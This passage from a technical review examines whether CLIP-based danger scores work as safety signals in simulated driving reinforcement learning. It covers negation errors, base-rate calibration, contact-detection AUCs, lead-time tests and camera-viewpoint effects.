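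A score this low suggests CLIP largely ignores the negation. For a picture of a cat, the right answer might be "This image does not include a dog", and a wrong one "This image does not include a cat". A model that ignores "not" matches the word "cat" to the cat in the picture and picks the wrong answer. Alhamoud and colleagues found that CLIP-type models often give "a dog" and "no dog" nearly the same embedding.

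Larger models did no better, and neither did SigLIP. Further training on millions of synthetic captions with negation raised accuracy on the multiple-choice questions by 28% according to the paper's abstract and 40% according to its introduction. But *Bi-MCQ* (2026) describes the problem as unresolved even after such training. Some researchers replace CLIP with models that answer questions about pictures, but these also struggle with negation. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 of them, and all seven model families did substantially worse on negated questions than on the originals.

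A safe sentence that negates a danger, such as "without collisions", can act as a danger sentence in the score. Suppose a crash scene raises the similarity to this sentence and to every danger sentence by 0.02, while the other safe sentences stay the same. With four safe sentences, the margin falls by 0.015 instead of 0.02. With two, it falls by only 0.01. The driving method VLM-RL has a single safe sentence, "the road is clear with no car accidents", so in the worst case a crash would leave its margin unchanged. The simplest fix is to describe what a safe scene contains, such as an empty lane ahead.

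### Three sets of sentences in training

Tetteh and Fleming made the one direct comparison of danger prompts in training, in September 2026. They used MetaDrive, a simulator that generates roads and traffic. Its Easy setting has short roads and light traffic, and its Hard setting has long roads and dense traffic. They trained agents with three sets of sentences:

- The default set has four safe and four danger sentences, such as "the car is about to crash into another vehicle".
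- The generic set has one of each. The safe sentence is "the car is driving safely", and the danger sentence describes the car as being in an unsafe situation.
- The action-specific set has two of each, including "the car has clear space ahead with no imminent collision".

They then measured the catastrophe rate, the share of test episodes whose cost exceeded four times the budget.

| Sentences | Easy | Hard |
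|---|---|---|
| No CLIP signal | 14.0% | 31.6% |
| Default | 32.7% | 19.4% |
| Generic | 26.0% | 22.2% |
| Action-specific | 23.3% | 20.4% |

All three prompt sets were associated with fewer catastrophes on Hard and more on Easy, so whether the signal appeared to help depended on the setting rather than the wording.

Tetteh and Fleming draw no conclusion about the effect of wording. They call the Hard results descriptive because they did not compute confidence intervals for the comparison. Chance alone could produce differences of this size. When they trained the default configuration a second time, its catastrophe rate changed by 8.2 points on Hard and 7.5 on Easy. The three prompt sets differ by 2.8 points on Hard. They differ by 9.4 on Easy, but that comparison uses only three training runs per set.

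A few runs can also be misleading. On Hard, the default set lowered the catastrophe rate by 12.2 points over all ten runs, and the generic set lowered it by 9.4. In the first three runs alone, the reductions were 18.7 and 5.3 points, which made the effect of wording look much larger.

In a second simulator, Bullet Safety-Gym, a car has to reach a goal among hazards. The rates there were between 11.7% and 14.0% for the three sets and 13.8% without CLIP. Each set again had three runs, and the simulator cannot repeat the same starting positions for different agents. Tetteh and Fleming therefore do not treat the small differences as "evidence of a prompt effect".

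Even with more runs, this design could not isolate the effect of wording, since the sets also differ in their number of sentences. Catastrophe rates are also an indirect measure of the scores, because the sentences influenced the agent almost entirely through a bonus of at most 0.1 per step. Two sets could give quite different scores and still produce similar driving.

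## What happens to the score when danger is rare?

However carefully someone words the sentences, a softmax over one safe and one danger sentence starts from even odds. Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. In its odds form, with x as the frame:

P(danger | x) / P(safe | x) = [P(danger) / P(safe)] × [P(x | danger) / P(x | safe)]

The first factor on the right is the prior odds, which depend only on the base rate. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how common such a frame is among dangerous frames divided by how common it is among safe ones.

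A softmax output of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, which, with even prior odds, implies a likelihood ratio of 9. If only 1% of frames are dangerous, the prior odds are 1 to 99, so the odds of danger are 9 to 99 and the probability is about 8%. The 90% is about eleven times too high, even if the likelihood ratio is correct.

At this base rate, a frame needs a likelihood ratio of 99 to have even a 50% chance of being dangerous. At CLIP's usual temperature of 0.01, the danger sentence's similarity would have to be 0.046 higher than the safe sentence's. Such frames hardly occur on the simulated racetrack. In their October 2026 paper, Tetteh and Fleming found that, from the driver's position, the safe sentences had the higher average similarity on 99% of steps.

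### Correcting for a different base rate

The same problem arises in medicine. Researchers often train a model on equal numbers of ill and healthy people, then use it where the illness is rare. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the general correction. If πᵢ is the old base rate of class i and πᵢ′ the new one, then

P′(i | x) = (πᵢ′/πᵢ) · P(i | x) / Σⱼ (πⱼ′/πⱼ) · P(j | x)

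Each probability is multiplied by the ratio of new to old base rate, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proves the version for two classes, which is simplest in odds:

new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

With two sentences, the old prior odds are 1, which gives the 8% above. The correction keeps the frames in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change.

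Both derivations assume that the proportions of dangerous and safe frames change, but that the frames in each class look the same as before. A learning car can easily break this assumption. Suppose a score is high on 80% of head-on crashes, 10% of sideways scrapes and 5% of safe frames. While nine contacts in ten are head-on, a high score has a likelihood ratio of 14.6. Once the car has learned to avoid obstacles ahead and nine contacts in ten are scrapes, the ratio is only 3.4. At a base rate of 1%, the correct probability for a high score is then 3%, but updating only the base rate would give 13%. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* addresses cases like this by dividing each class into subclasses whose shares can change separately.

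If nobody knows the new base rate, the method of Saerens and colleagues can estimate it from unlabelled data. It corrects the probabilities using a first guess, takes the average of the corrected probabilities as the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. They tested this on artificial data with a network trained on two equally common classes. When one class made up 10% of the new data, the method estimated 14.7%. Correcting with that estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved with the true rate.

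This only works if the original probabilities are reasonably accurate, and CLIP's probably aren't. In Tetteh and Fleming's sample of 2,400 driving frames, the safe sentences had a higher average score than the danger sentences in every frame, so a softmax over the two averages would always imply a likelihood ratio below 1 for danger. Each round would lower the estimated base rate, eventually to zero, regardless of the actual crash rate.

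Another approach is to impose a known distribution on CLIP's outputs. *Improving Zero-Shot Models with Label Distribution Priors* (2022) does this by training a small network to adapt CLIP's image embeddings. When CLIP was used to guess people's ages from photographs, the average error with six different prompts ranged from 8.0 to 14.4 years. Imposing the known age distribution cut that range to 5.7 to 6.8 years, so the choice of prompt also mattered less. For danger, matching the right distribution is not enough, because exactly 1% of frames could get high probabilities, as they should, and still be the wrong frames.

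### The racetrack contact test

Tetteh and Fleming tested how well the confidence gate, κ = |2σ(s(m − c)) − 1|, picks out frames in which a car is touching something. They used two levels of the FormulaOne simulator, L1 and L2. Both have 200 barriers, but L2 has more of them near the checkpoints. On each level, five trained policies drove five episodes each, which gave 25,000 frames.

They compared the default gate (centre c = 0, steepness s = 100) with an adjusted gate set by their rule, which uses the median and spread of the margins. In this test, they applied the rule to the same frames they used to test the gate.

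| | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|
| Frames with contact | 83 (0.33%) | 269 (1.08%) |
| AUC, default gate | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| AUC, adjusted gate | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Recall when κ above 0.2 raises an alarm | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Recall when κ above 0.3 raises an alarm | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Precision of the adjusted gate | below 0.02 | below 0.13 |

On L1, there are 300 frames without contact for every frame with contact. Even with an AUC of 0.82, an average of 18% of the 24,917 contact-free frames, or about 4,500, score higher than a given contact frame.

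The number of false alarms can be calculated from the recall and precision. With a threshold of 0.2 on L1, the gate had a recall of 0.99, so it caught 82 of the 83 contact frames. Its precision was below 0.02, so it must have flagged more than 4,100 frames, over 4,000 of them false alarms. The 25,000 frames cover about 17 minutes of driving, during which the cars were in contact for 3.3 seconds and the false alarms lasted for more than two and a half minutes. On L2, the gate caught 234 contact frames at the same threshold and flagged at least 1,800 frames in total.

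The true numbers are probably higher, because the fitting rule guarantees many alarms. With its usual setting, κ exceeds 0.2 whenever a margin is more than 0.37 interquartile ranges from the median. At least a quarter of the frames, or 6,250 per level, must be that far away. If the margins followed a bell curve, about 62% of the frames would be.

The number of independent events is also small. A car that hits a barrier may stay in contact for many steps, so the 83 contact frames on L1 may come from only a few collisions.

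### Why the default gate ranked frames backwards

Contact frames had lower margins than other frames, as one would hope, since a low margin means a relatively better match with the danger sentences. But nearly all the margins were positive and the default gate is centred at zero, so the gate's value rises with the margin and is lower for contact frames.

The adjusted gate is centred in the middle of the distribution of margins. Because the formula takes an absolute value, unusually low margins get high gate values, as unusually high ones do. The table shows the gate's value at each group's median margin, calculated from the published settings.

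| Frames | Median margin | Default gate | Adjusted gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, contact | 0.0115 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| L1, no contact | 0.0225 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| L2, contact | 0.0144 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| L2, no contact | 0.0195 | 0.75 | 0.00 |

The adjusted gate measures how unusual a frame's margin is rather than how dangerous the frame looks, so unusually high margins also get high values. On L1, a frame with a margin of 0.0331 looks much safer than the median frame, yet its adjusted gate value is 0.65, the same as for the typical contact frame.

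On L1, the fold isn't needed. Every contact frame there had a margin below the centre, and reversing the sign of the margin gave an AUC of 0.87, better than the adjusted gate's 0.82. On L2, the fold does help, since reversing the sign would give only about 0.66. This is probably because 29% of the contact frames on L2 had margins at or above the centre. Some of those margins were probably unusually high, meaning CLIP scored the frames as exceptionally safe.

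Tetteh and Fleming read these results very differently in June and in September. In June they called the test a held-out validation and the gate "a genuine danger predictor". They described the default gate's AUCs of 0.13 and 0.34 as "near chance", reasoning that values close to 1 on every frame could not separate the frames. But a score that cannot separate frames has an AUC of 0.5. An AUC of 0.13 is further from 0.5 than 0.82 is, and indicates a strong ranking in the wrong direction.

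In September, Tetteh and Fleming called the ranking inverted and explained the fold. They also noted that they had fitted and tested the adjusted gate on the same frames, and concluded that the test "does not establish a directional danger score". The numbers support this second interpretation.

Fitting the rule on the test frames affects the result here, even though the rule uses no labels. In actual training, the rule uses frames from a car acting at random, and across five runs the centre ranged from 0.014 to 0.029 and the steepness from 109 to 562. A centre of 0.014 is almost the same as the median margin of contact frames on L2. The typical contact frame would then get a gate value near zero and the typical contact-free frame at least 0.29, so the ranking would be backwards again.

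The margins also show why correcting for the base rate isn't enough. At a temperature of 0.01, a softmax over the two group averages gives the typical contact frame on L2 a 19% probability of danger and the typical contact-free frame 12%. Correcting from even odds to the true base rate of 1.08% lowers these to 0.26% and 0.16%. The original probabilities were far too high, but the corrected ones are too low, since even the typical contact frame is now well below the base rate. The correction is valid only if the softmax is right when danger and safety are equally common, and here it isn't, because the safe sentences score higher on almost every frame.

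### Measures that hide the problem, and measures that show it

*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out that a constant forecast at the base rate has a perfect ECE. When events are rare, even a constant forecast of zero scores well. On L2, forecasting zero probability of contact for every frame would give an ECE of 1.1%, lower than CLIP's 2.0% on ImageNet.

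The Brier score has the same weakness. A constant forecast at the base rate b scores b(1 − b), which is close to the perfect score of zero when b is small. *MIRROR* (Nagarajan and Venkatapathy, 2026) gives an example from a network for detecting 14 findings in chest X-rays. The network's Brier score was 0.045, only slightly better than the 0.047 of a forecast that ignores the image. At the default threshold of 50%, it never reported 11 of the 14 findings in any of 12,000 test images. It still ranked images better than chance for every finding, with an average precision between 1.6 and 6.8 times the base rate, where a random ranking would only match the base rate.

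Drummond and Holte, in *Severe Class Imbalance*, argue that a useful classifier must clearly outperform a trivial solution, such as always choosing the more common class. The Brier skill score builds in this kind of comparison:

Brier skill = 1 − Brier / (b(1 − b))

The skill score is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for a forecast that always gives the base rate, and negative for anything worse than that. The X-ray network's figures give a skill score of about 0.04.

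The next table shows how four invented forecasts for the 25,000 frames on L2, of which 269 show contact, score on several measures. The third and fourth forecasts single out the same 400 frames, half of which show contact. The third gives these frames a 50% probability of contact, and the fourth gives them 95%. Both give every other frame 0.28%, the actual rate of contact among those remaining frames.

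| Forecast | ECE | Brier skill | Average precision | Error on the 400 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% for every frame | 1.1% | −1% | 1.1% | – |
| 1.08% for every frame | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | – |
| 50% for the 400 frames | 0% | 37% | 37% | 0 points |
| 95% for the 400 frames | 0.7% | 6% | 37% | 45 points |

The fourth forecast is badly overconfident in the 400 frames where it warns of danger, but its ECE is only 0.7% because those frames are 1.6% of the total. Average precision shows that the two constant forecasts are uninformative, but it cannot distinguish the third from the fourth because it depends only on the ranking. Brier skill falls from 37% for the third to 6% for the fourth. The most direct check is to look only at the highest-scoring frames and compare their stated probability with how often contact occurred.

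That check needs a lot of data, because few frames have high scores. A statistical test can show whether a gap is larger than chance would produce. *TCE* (2023) proposes a calibration measure based on such tests. On a very unbalanced dataset of web pages, ECE was small for several of five types of model, but by the test-based measure, none of the five was well calibrated.

### The base rate moves during training

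In the racing simulator, the contact rate is roughly the average episode cost divided by the 1,000 steps in an episode. The budget of 25 therefore sets a target of at most 2.5%, and constrained training is meant to change the base rate.

Tetteh and Fleming's September paper evaluates an untrained policy because one training run saved only its starting point. The table compares this policy with the two finished runs of the same method on L2 and with ordinary reinforcement learning that ignores cost. The last column gives the correct probability for a frame with a softmax output of 90%, assuming its likelihood ratio of 9 is correct and doesn't change.

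| Policy | Average cost | Contact rate | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on reward only | 342 | 34% | 82% |
| Untrained | 308 | 31% | 80% |
| Constrained, first run | 27 | 2.7% | 20% |
| Constrained, second run | 16 | 1.6% | 13% |

A correction fitted to the untrained car would turn the 90% into 80%, which would be right at the start of training but four to six times too high by the end. The policy trained only on reward shows that practice alone doesn't lower the rate. Whether the rate falls depends on what the agent is learning to do.

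Driving less explains only part of the fall in contact. The two constrained cars travelled about half as far as the untrained one, but contact fell by a factor of 11 in one run and 19 in the other. No car completed the first stage of the track. The reason for the fall makes no difference to the prior odds used in calibration, though a car that barely moves probably also sees different frames from one that drives well.

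The contact rate still changes late in training. One run with the adjusted gate had an average cost of 22 over its last ten rounds but 36 in the final round, which correspond to contact rates of 2.2% and 3.6%. Because the simulator counts contacts, the prior odds could be updated after every round. The likelihood ratio is harder to keep current because it depends on what contact looks like given how the car now drives. Estimating it takes new examples of contact, which become scarcer as the car improves.

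## Does the score respond to the hazard itself?

Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and base-rate corrections adjust a score without changing what makes it go up or down. If the score responds to something that tends to accompany crashes, rather than to the hazard itself, a correction works only while the two keep occurring together.

In an invented example, a score responds to how much of the track is in view. Contact follows 30% of the frames that show little track on a narrow track with barriers on both sides, but only 2% of such frames on a wide track with run-off areas. A correction based on the narrow track would give 30% on the wide one too, fifteen times the actual rate, and more data from the narrow track would not fix this error.

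### The claim of advance warning

In June 2026, Tetteh and Fleming stated that CLIP can detect danger before a collision happens, and they built their training method on that idea. They offered three pieces of evidence:

- In a plot of a single drive on FormulaOne-L2, the danger score rose several steps before contact.
- Across bins of frames, the danger score had a rank correlation of 0.19 with the probability of collision. The correlation is very unlikely to be a product of chance, but it is weak, and it does not show whether the score rose before contact or during it.
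- The confidence gate had AUCs of 0.82 and 0.78, but for contact at the current step, not for contact to come.

One drive cannot show how often the score also rises when no collision follows. Measuring that requires comparing the frames before contact with all other frames across many drives.

### The lead-time test

Tetteh and Fleming ran such a test in September. They recorded 180 episodes per group from two groups of policies trained on L2, one without CLIP and one with the CLIP bonus and the adjusted gate. A step without contact counted as positive if contact followed within the next K steps, where K was 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 or 40 (40 steps last 1.6 seconds).

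They computed the AUC of the gate, the danger score, the safe score and the margin, both with raw values and after standardising within each episode. Standardising subtracts the episode's average and divides by its standard deviation, which removes differences between drives. All 96 AUCs (two groups, six horizons, four scores and two versions) lay between 0.149 and 0.497.

| Score | AUC, raw | AUC, standardised within episodes |
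|---|---|---|
| Danger score | 0.199–0.452 | 0.348–0.462 |
| Margin | 0.173–0.320 | 0.356–0.493 |
| Safe score | 0.149–0.398 | 0.322–0.465 |
| Gate | 0.172–0.320 | 0.371–0.497 |
| Steps since the start (control) | 0.512–0.614 | 0.512–0.614 |

An AUC above 0.5 means that a score is higher before contact. The danger score was lower before contact, which contradicts the June claim. The control does not use the picture, but it predicted contact better than the danger score did because contacts tend to come late in an episode.

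The safe score and the margin should both fall as danger grows, so for them an AUC below 0.5 is the desired result. Reversed so that higher is better, the margin's raw AUCs are 0.68 to 0.83. After standardising, they drop to between 0.51 and 0.64, so part of the raw result came from differences between whole drives rather than from changes shortly before contact.

Tetteh and Fleming had decided in advance that, to pass, the standardised gate had to reach an AUC of at least 0.60 at 20 or 40 steps. It failed in both directions. In the reverse direction, it reached 0.581 at 20 steps for the policies trained without CLIP, and at most 0.519 at any horizon for the others.

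They also correlated the danger score with the simulator's cost from 10 steps earlier to 20 steps later. The correlation hardly changed with the delay, staying between −0.359 and −0.349 for the policies trained without CLIP and between −0.068 and −0.066 for those trained with it. A warning signal should correlate most strongly with cost a little way into the future. The test covered only this racetrack. In June, Tetteh and Fleming had attributed a good result in MetaDrive's medium traffic to the warning that merging cars give, but they never measured the score's timing there.

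### Contact onsets and matched frames

In their October paper, Tetteh and Fleming instead study what makes the score change at all. They recorded drives by agents that never received a CLIP score and scored the frames afterwards, so the score could not have influenced the driving. Three policies drove 180 episodes, which contained 130 contact onsets. An onset is a contact that follows at least 20 contact-free steps, so repeated bumps against the same barrier don't count separately.

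For each onset, they averaged the default gate's values at 5, 10 and 15 steps before contact. They defined the deviation as the difference between this average and the gate's value at a contact-free moment in the same episode.

The gate fell by an average of 0.16, on a scale of 0 to 1, about 20 steps (0.8 seconds) before contact. It then stayed at the lower level as the car closed in. Since the margin was positive on 99% of steps, a lower gate value almost always means a lower margin.

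An approaching barrier could explain the drop. To check, Tetteh and Fleming compared each frame before contact with contact-free frames that had a hazard in a similar position. They matched frames in five ways, using combinations of distance, direction and time to contact. Matching should have removed the drop if the barrier's nearness caused it, but the drop shrank only slightly, to between 0.131 and 0.153.

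They then divided the onsets by where the hazards were. The deviations are in standard deviations of the score within an episode.

| Hazards shortly before contact | Deviation | 95% interval | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest hazard close | −0.34 | −1.07 to +0.33 | 38 |
| Nearest hazard far | −1.37 | −1.79 to −0.96 | 44 |
| A hazard within 45° of straight ahead | −0.79 | −1.24 to −0.34 | 67 |
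| No hazard within 45° of straight ahead | −1.80 | −2.40 to −1.20 | 8 |

A hazard detector should show the opposite pattern, with the largest change when a barrier is close and in front. The comparison is not conclusive, because Tetteh and Fleming did not test the differences between rows, the intervals for close and far hazards overlap slightly, and the last row comes from only eight episodes. When they redrew the contact-free comparison moments 200 times, the deviation for far hazards was distinguishable from zero every time, while the deviation for close hazards was distinguishable only 10% of the time.

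### What the captions contribute

CLIP can only express a difference between safety and danger through the difference between the two groups of captions. Let v be the frame's embedding, p the average embedding of the four safe captions and n the average of the four danger captions. Then

margin = v · (p − n)

shared score = v · (p + n) / 2

The shared score measures how well a frame matches all eight captions, safe and dangerous alike. Across nine policies, it fell by 0.42 standard deviations before contact, 73% as much as the margin, which fell by 0.58.

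The 73% shows that a score that doesn't distinguish danger from safety drops nearly as much before contact as one designed to do so. It doesn't mean that the shared part makes up 73% of the margin, because whatever the captions have in common cancels out of the margin. If a frame's similarity to every caption drops by 0.01, the shared score drops by 0.01 and the margin stays the same. If the safe similarities drop by 0.02 and the danger similarities by 0.01, the shared score drops by 0.015 and the margin by 0.01. The published cosines between captions show that the directions p − n and p + n are almost at right angles, so the arithmetic doesn't force the two scores to fall together.

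The division into safe and danger captions still matters somewhat. Tetteh and Fleming tried all 70 ways to split the eight captions into two groups of four. The intended split had the third-largest drop, and the two splits with larger drops both mixed safe and danger captions. The intended split had ranked eighth with only three policies, so its exact rank means little.

They also replaced the safe captions and measured how the average similarity to each new set changed before contact.

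| Captions | Example | Deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original safe | "centered on the track and driving safely" | −0.53 | −0.87 to −0.19 |
| Negated safe | "not centered on the track and … not driving safely" | −0.51 | −0.84 to −0.17 |
| Absurd | "the racecar is made of cheese" | −0.36 | −0.73 to +0.00 |
| Unrelated | "a bowl of fruit on a wooden table" | +0.44 | +0.03 to +0.86 |

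Reversing the meaning of the safe captions had almost no effect. By itself, this is weak evidence about hazards, because Alhamoud and colleagues showed that CLIP handles negation badly in general. The cheese captions are a better test because they make no claim about driving. Similarity to them also fell, although the interval just includes zero. Similarity to captions about fruit bowls and violinists rose.

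Individual captions followed the same pattern. Before contact, similarity to "the racecar is off the track and unsafe" fell by 0.53 standard deviations, but it would have to rise to serve as a warning. Similarity to "the car is colliding with obstacles" fell by 0.08, which is indistinguishable from no change.

### A score that carries information without detecting hazards

Tetteh and Fleming conclude that the score measures how closely a frame resembles the scene that all the captions share, a racecar on a track. When a car goes off course, the track moves out of view and the frame looks less like that scene, so the score drops. This can happen before a barrier comes into view, which would explain why the drop is large when hazards are far away and why matching frames by distance doesn't remove it.

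The reading explains the shared score well but the margin less completely, because the margin also requires the safe captions to lose more similarity than the danger captions. Perhaps the safe captions describe orderly driving on the track more closely, in which case the margin partly measures being on course. That would be relevant to safety, but it isn't what the caption "about to crash into the barrier" describes.

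Language may not be necessary to get a signal before contact. The amount of edge detail in the frames, which can be computed without captions or CLIP, changed by 0.67 standard deviations before contact, compared with 1.10 for the margin on the same three policies. With so few policies, the difference could be due to chance. Other measures, based on how unusual a frame's embedding is, did clearly worse than the margin.

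The September and October results are compatible, although September's showed no warning and October's showed a change 20 steps ahead. In both, the gate was lower before contact. The September test used every step and every contact to check whether any score rises as a warning should. The October test checked whether the score changes at all around isolated contacts. The sizes are also compatible. The October drop averaged 0.45 standard deviations over ten policies. For a bell-shaped score, that gives a reversed AUC of about 0.62, not far from the 0.58 that September's policies without CLIP reached at 20 steps.

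The score can therefore help predict contact without detecting hazards. The drop could serve as a weak alarm for this track and camera. Even if the trained agent drove better, that would not show what the score detects, because agents in MetaDrive had a similar catastrophe rate when a constant replaced the gate.

### Four cameras, one drive

If a score detected hazards, it should work from any viewpoint that shows them. Tetteh and Fleming rendered the same drives through four cameras, so the car's movements and contacts were identical and only the picture differed. They repeated this in two other simulated tasks, CarButton1 and PointGoal1, with captions suited to each. An asterisk marks a deviation whose 95% interval excludes zero.

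| Task | Driver's view | Chase camera | Overhead, near | Overhead, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormulaOne | −0.45* | −0.14 | −0.08 | −0.05 |
| CarButton1 | −0.22* | −0.15* | −0.22* | −0.12 |
| PointGoal1 | 0.00 | +0.05 | −0.58* | −0.36* |

On the racetrack, the score dropped clearly only in the driver's view. Tetteh and Fleming predicted the same for the other two tasks and were wrong about both. In PointGoal1, the score dropped only in the view from above. In MetaDrive, which they rendered from above, the score showed no deviation at any of 51 time points around 416 contacts.

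Making the hazards in PointGoal1 easier to see from the side barely changed the gap between the overhead view and the driver's view, which suggests that visibility does not explain it. The hazards are flat discs two centimetres high, easy to see from above but almost invisible from the side. Tetteh and Fleming made them thirty times taller, which did not change the agents' movements because agents pass through the discs without bumping into them. They have no other rule for predicting which camera will work, so anyone who moves a camera would have to test the score again.

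### Larger models and a model that answers questions

The results so far on captions and hazard positions are for the smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/32. Tetteh and Fleming also scored the same frames with the larger ViT-L/14 and with Qwen2-VL-7B, which answered a yes-or-no question about each caption. They also tried two short labels, "safe driving conditions" and "driving danger or imminent collision", in addition to the eight captions.

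| Model | Captions | Safe score | Danger score | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | Eight | −0.53* | −0.23 | −0.85* |
| ViT-L/14 | Eight | +0.14 | +0.84* | −0.71* |
| ViT-B/32 | Two labels | −0.18 | +0.39* | −0.69* |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Two labels | −0.41* | +0.23 | −0.35* |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Eight | −0.59* | +0.29* | −0.52* |

The danger score does rise before contact in some of these combinations. Tetteh and Fleming attribute this to how far apart the model places safe and dangerous captions. In ViT-B/32, the average cosine between a safe caption and a danger caption is 0.883, the same as between two safe captions. The average embeddings of the two groups are only about 16 degrees apart, so anything that lowers one group's score tends to lower the other's. The angle is 24 degrees in ViT-L/14, and 32 degrees between the two short labels in ViT-B/32.

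Separation cannot be the whole explanation, because the widest angle did not produce the largest rise. It is hard to say more with only two CLIP models and two sets of captions.

The rise in ViT-L/14 is the best evidence in the audit that a CLIP danger score can warn of contact. It appeared in all 200 redraws of the comparison moments, whereas Qwen2-VL's rise with eight captions appeared in 72% of them. But Tetteh and Fleming rewrote the captions and compared near and far hazards only on ViT-B/32. ViT-L/14 might be responding to the barrier or to some other part of the scene that its better-separated captions pick up.

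### Three accidents in VLM-RL

Huang and colleagues, who trained a car in the CARLA simulator using one sentence describing safety and one describing danger, also found that model size matters. During a side collision, the reward from ViT-B/32 stayed near −0.02. The reward from ViT-bigG-14, which has over a billion parameters, dropped to −0.14 and recovered as the cars separated.

They plotted the similarities for three accidents:

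- As the car ran into the back of another, similarity to the safe sentence fell and similarity to the danger sentence rose. The reward fell, as intended.
- In a side collision, similarity to the safe sentence did not fall noticeably, but similarity to the danger sentence peaked. The reward still dipped.
- When the car left the road, both similarities fell. The reward stayed almost flat, so the car received little penalty from CLIP.

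Huang and colleagues blame the last failure on the sentences, which describe collisions but not leaving the road. Another explanation is that both sentences mention a road, so a view with less road matches both less well, which would be the same effect as on the racetrack. The rear-end collision is evidence that the score does respond to the hazard, because the two similarities moved in opposite directions as the cars came together. These are single examples, though, and without contact-free drives for comparison we cannot tell how often the same pattern appears when nothing is wrong.

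### Photographs of real roads

Simulated frames look unlike most of CLIP's training images, so the score might work better on real photographs. *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection* (Richards, 2026) tests how stable a CLIP hazard score is on 2,000 real road images. The score is the image's highest similarity to any of six hazard sentences, such as "a cyclist in the lane", minus its highest similarity to any of five ordinary ones, such as "a clear lane ahead". An image counts as hazardous if the score is positive.

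Richards corrupted every image in seven ways, each at five strengths, and counted how often the verdict changed.

| Corruption | Verdict changed | Hazard to safe | Safe to hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 24.2% | 20.1% | 4.2% |
| Part of the image covered | 17.8% | 2.5% | 15.3% |
| Gaussian blur | 16.2% | 13.5% | 2.7% |
| Low light | 15.4% | 12.0% | 3.4% |
| JPEG compression | 10.8% | 10.2% | 0.7% |
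| Fog | 10.8% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| Lower resolution | 5.9% | 4.1% | 1.8% |

Most of these changes have nothing to do with the hazard, since a cyclist in the lane is still there when the photograph is blurred. Their direction is also worrying, because motion blur is most likely at high speed and darkness makes driving more dangerous, yet both mostly changed "hazard" to "safe".

Checking how far a corruption moves the image's embedding catches such failures fairly well for JPEG compression, where that distance had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the change in the hazard score. The correlation was only 0.27 for covered images, so a small movement could still change the verdict.

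The images had no hazard labels, so the study measures consistency, not accuracy. Richards notes that the lowest-scoring images showed open roads and the highest-scoring ones showed dense traffic or obstructions. This ranking is plausible, but a score that measured only how busy a scene is would also produce it.

Evidence from labelled dashcam video is limited. Avena and colleagues' zero-shot score ranked real accident clips somewhat better than chance. Greer, Keskar and colleagues (2026), in *Vision and Language*, are more optimistic. To screen quickly for unexpected hazards, including animals, debris and people falling into the road, they propose using the difference between CLIP's similarity scores for a hazard sentence and for a sentence such as "normal driving scene".

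They evaluated it on about 200 dashcam videos in which annotators had marked when each hazard was present. They divided the time when the marked interval and the alarm overlapped by the total time the two covered. If a hazard lasts from second 4 to second 8 and the alarm from second 6 to second 10, the result is 2/6, or 33%. They computed the same measure for the periods without a hazard and combined the two results.

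This design gives the score several advantages. Greer and colleagues chose each alarm threshold by testing many values on labelled hazard videos and keeping the best, so the method is no longer purely zero-shot. They also balanced the data to about 34,000 frames with a hazard and 34,000 without, which is far from the proportions on a real road. They did this by adding ordinary driving footage from elsewhere, so a score could do well partly by distinguishing one collection of videos from another.

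Another difficulty is that many hazards in the dashcam videos measure less than 50 by 50 pixels when the driver begins to react. CLIP's standard preprocessing shrinks an image until its shorter side is 224 pixels, then crops it to a square. In a frame of 1,280 by 720 pixels, a hazard 50 pixels wide would shrink to about 16 pixels, half the width of the patches into which ViT-B/32 divides an image. The crop would also remove 44% of the frame's width, including anything approaching from the far left or right.

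## What does a miscalibrated score do to the trained policy?

A learning agent responds to scores totaled over whole episodes, and an error that cancels out of one total can dominate another. The damage therefore depends on whether the score enters training as a reward, as a cost or through the multiplier.

### As a reward bonus

Adding a constant b to the reward on every frame doesn't change which policy is best in fixed-length episodes. If episodes can end early, a positive b rewards the agent for every extra step the episode lasts.

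In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell worked out which additions to a reward are always harmless. Let γ be the discount factor, the number slightly below 1 by which an agent reduces the value of a reward for each step of delay. A bonus for moving from state s to state s′ cannot change which policy is best if it has the form

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is any function of the state. A constant bonus b has this form if Φ = −b/(1 − γ) in every state. But Φ has to be zero once the episode is over, so the formula also requires a payment of b/(1 − γ) on the last step. This equals all the bonuses the agent would have collected by carrying on forever. Without it, the agent loses money whenever an episode ends.

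On the racetrack in Tetteh and Fleming's September paper, the ungated bonus is about 0.063 per step and γ is 0.99, so a crash that ended the episode would forfeit about 6.3 in discounted future bonuses. The constrained cars received less than 1 in reward from the track itself over a whole episode, so losing the bonus would outweigh everything else the car had to gain, whatever the images showed.

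Racetrack episodes always last 1,000 steps, so the car can't collect more per-step bonuses by prolonging an episode. In MetaDrive, collisions and leaving the road don't end an episode either, but episodes last "at most" 1,000 steps. If reaching the destination ends an episode, a bonus at every step rewards the car for arriving later.

### As an added cost

A cost has to fit within a budget, so an offset matters even when all episodes have the same length. Tetteh and Fleming's settings list a weight of 0.5 for adding the danger score to the simulator's cost. They never switched it on in the runs reported in September, so the following calculation is hypothetical. With the average danger score of 0.6257 from their trained cars, an episode would cost

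0.5 × 0.6257 × 1,000 ≈ 313

before the car touched anything. The budget is 25. Even the lowest score they recorded, 0.5940, would add up to 297 if the car saw nothing else, so no way of driving could meet the budget. A calibrated score averaging 1% would add 5.

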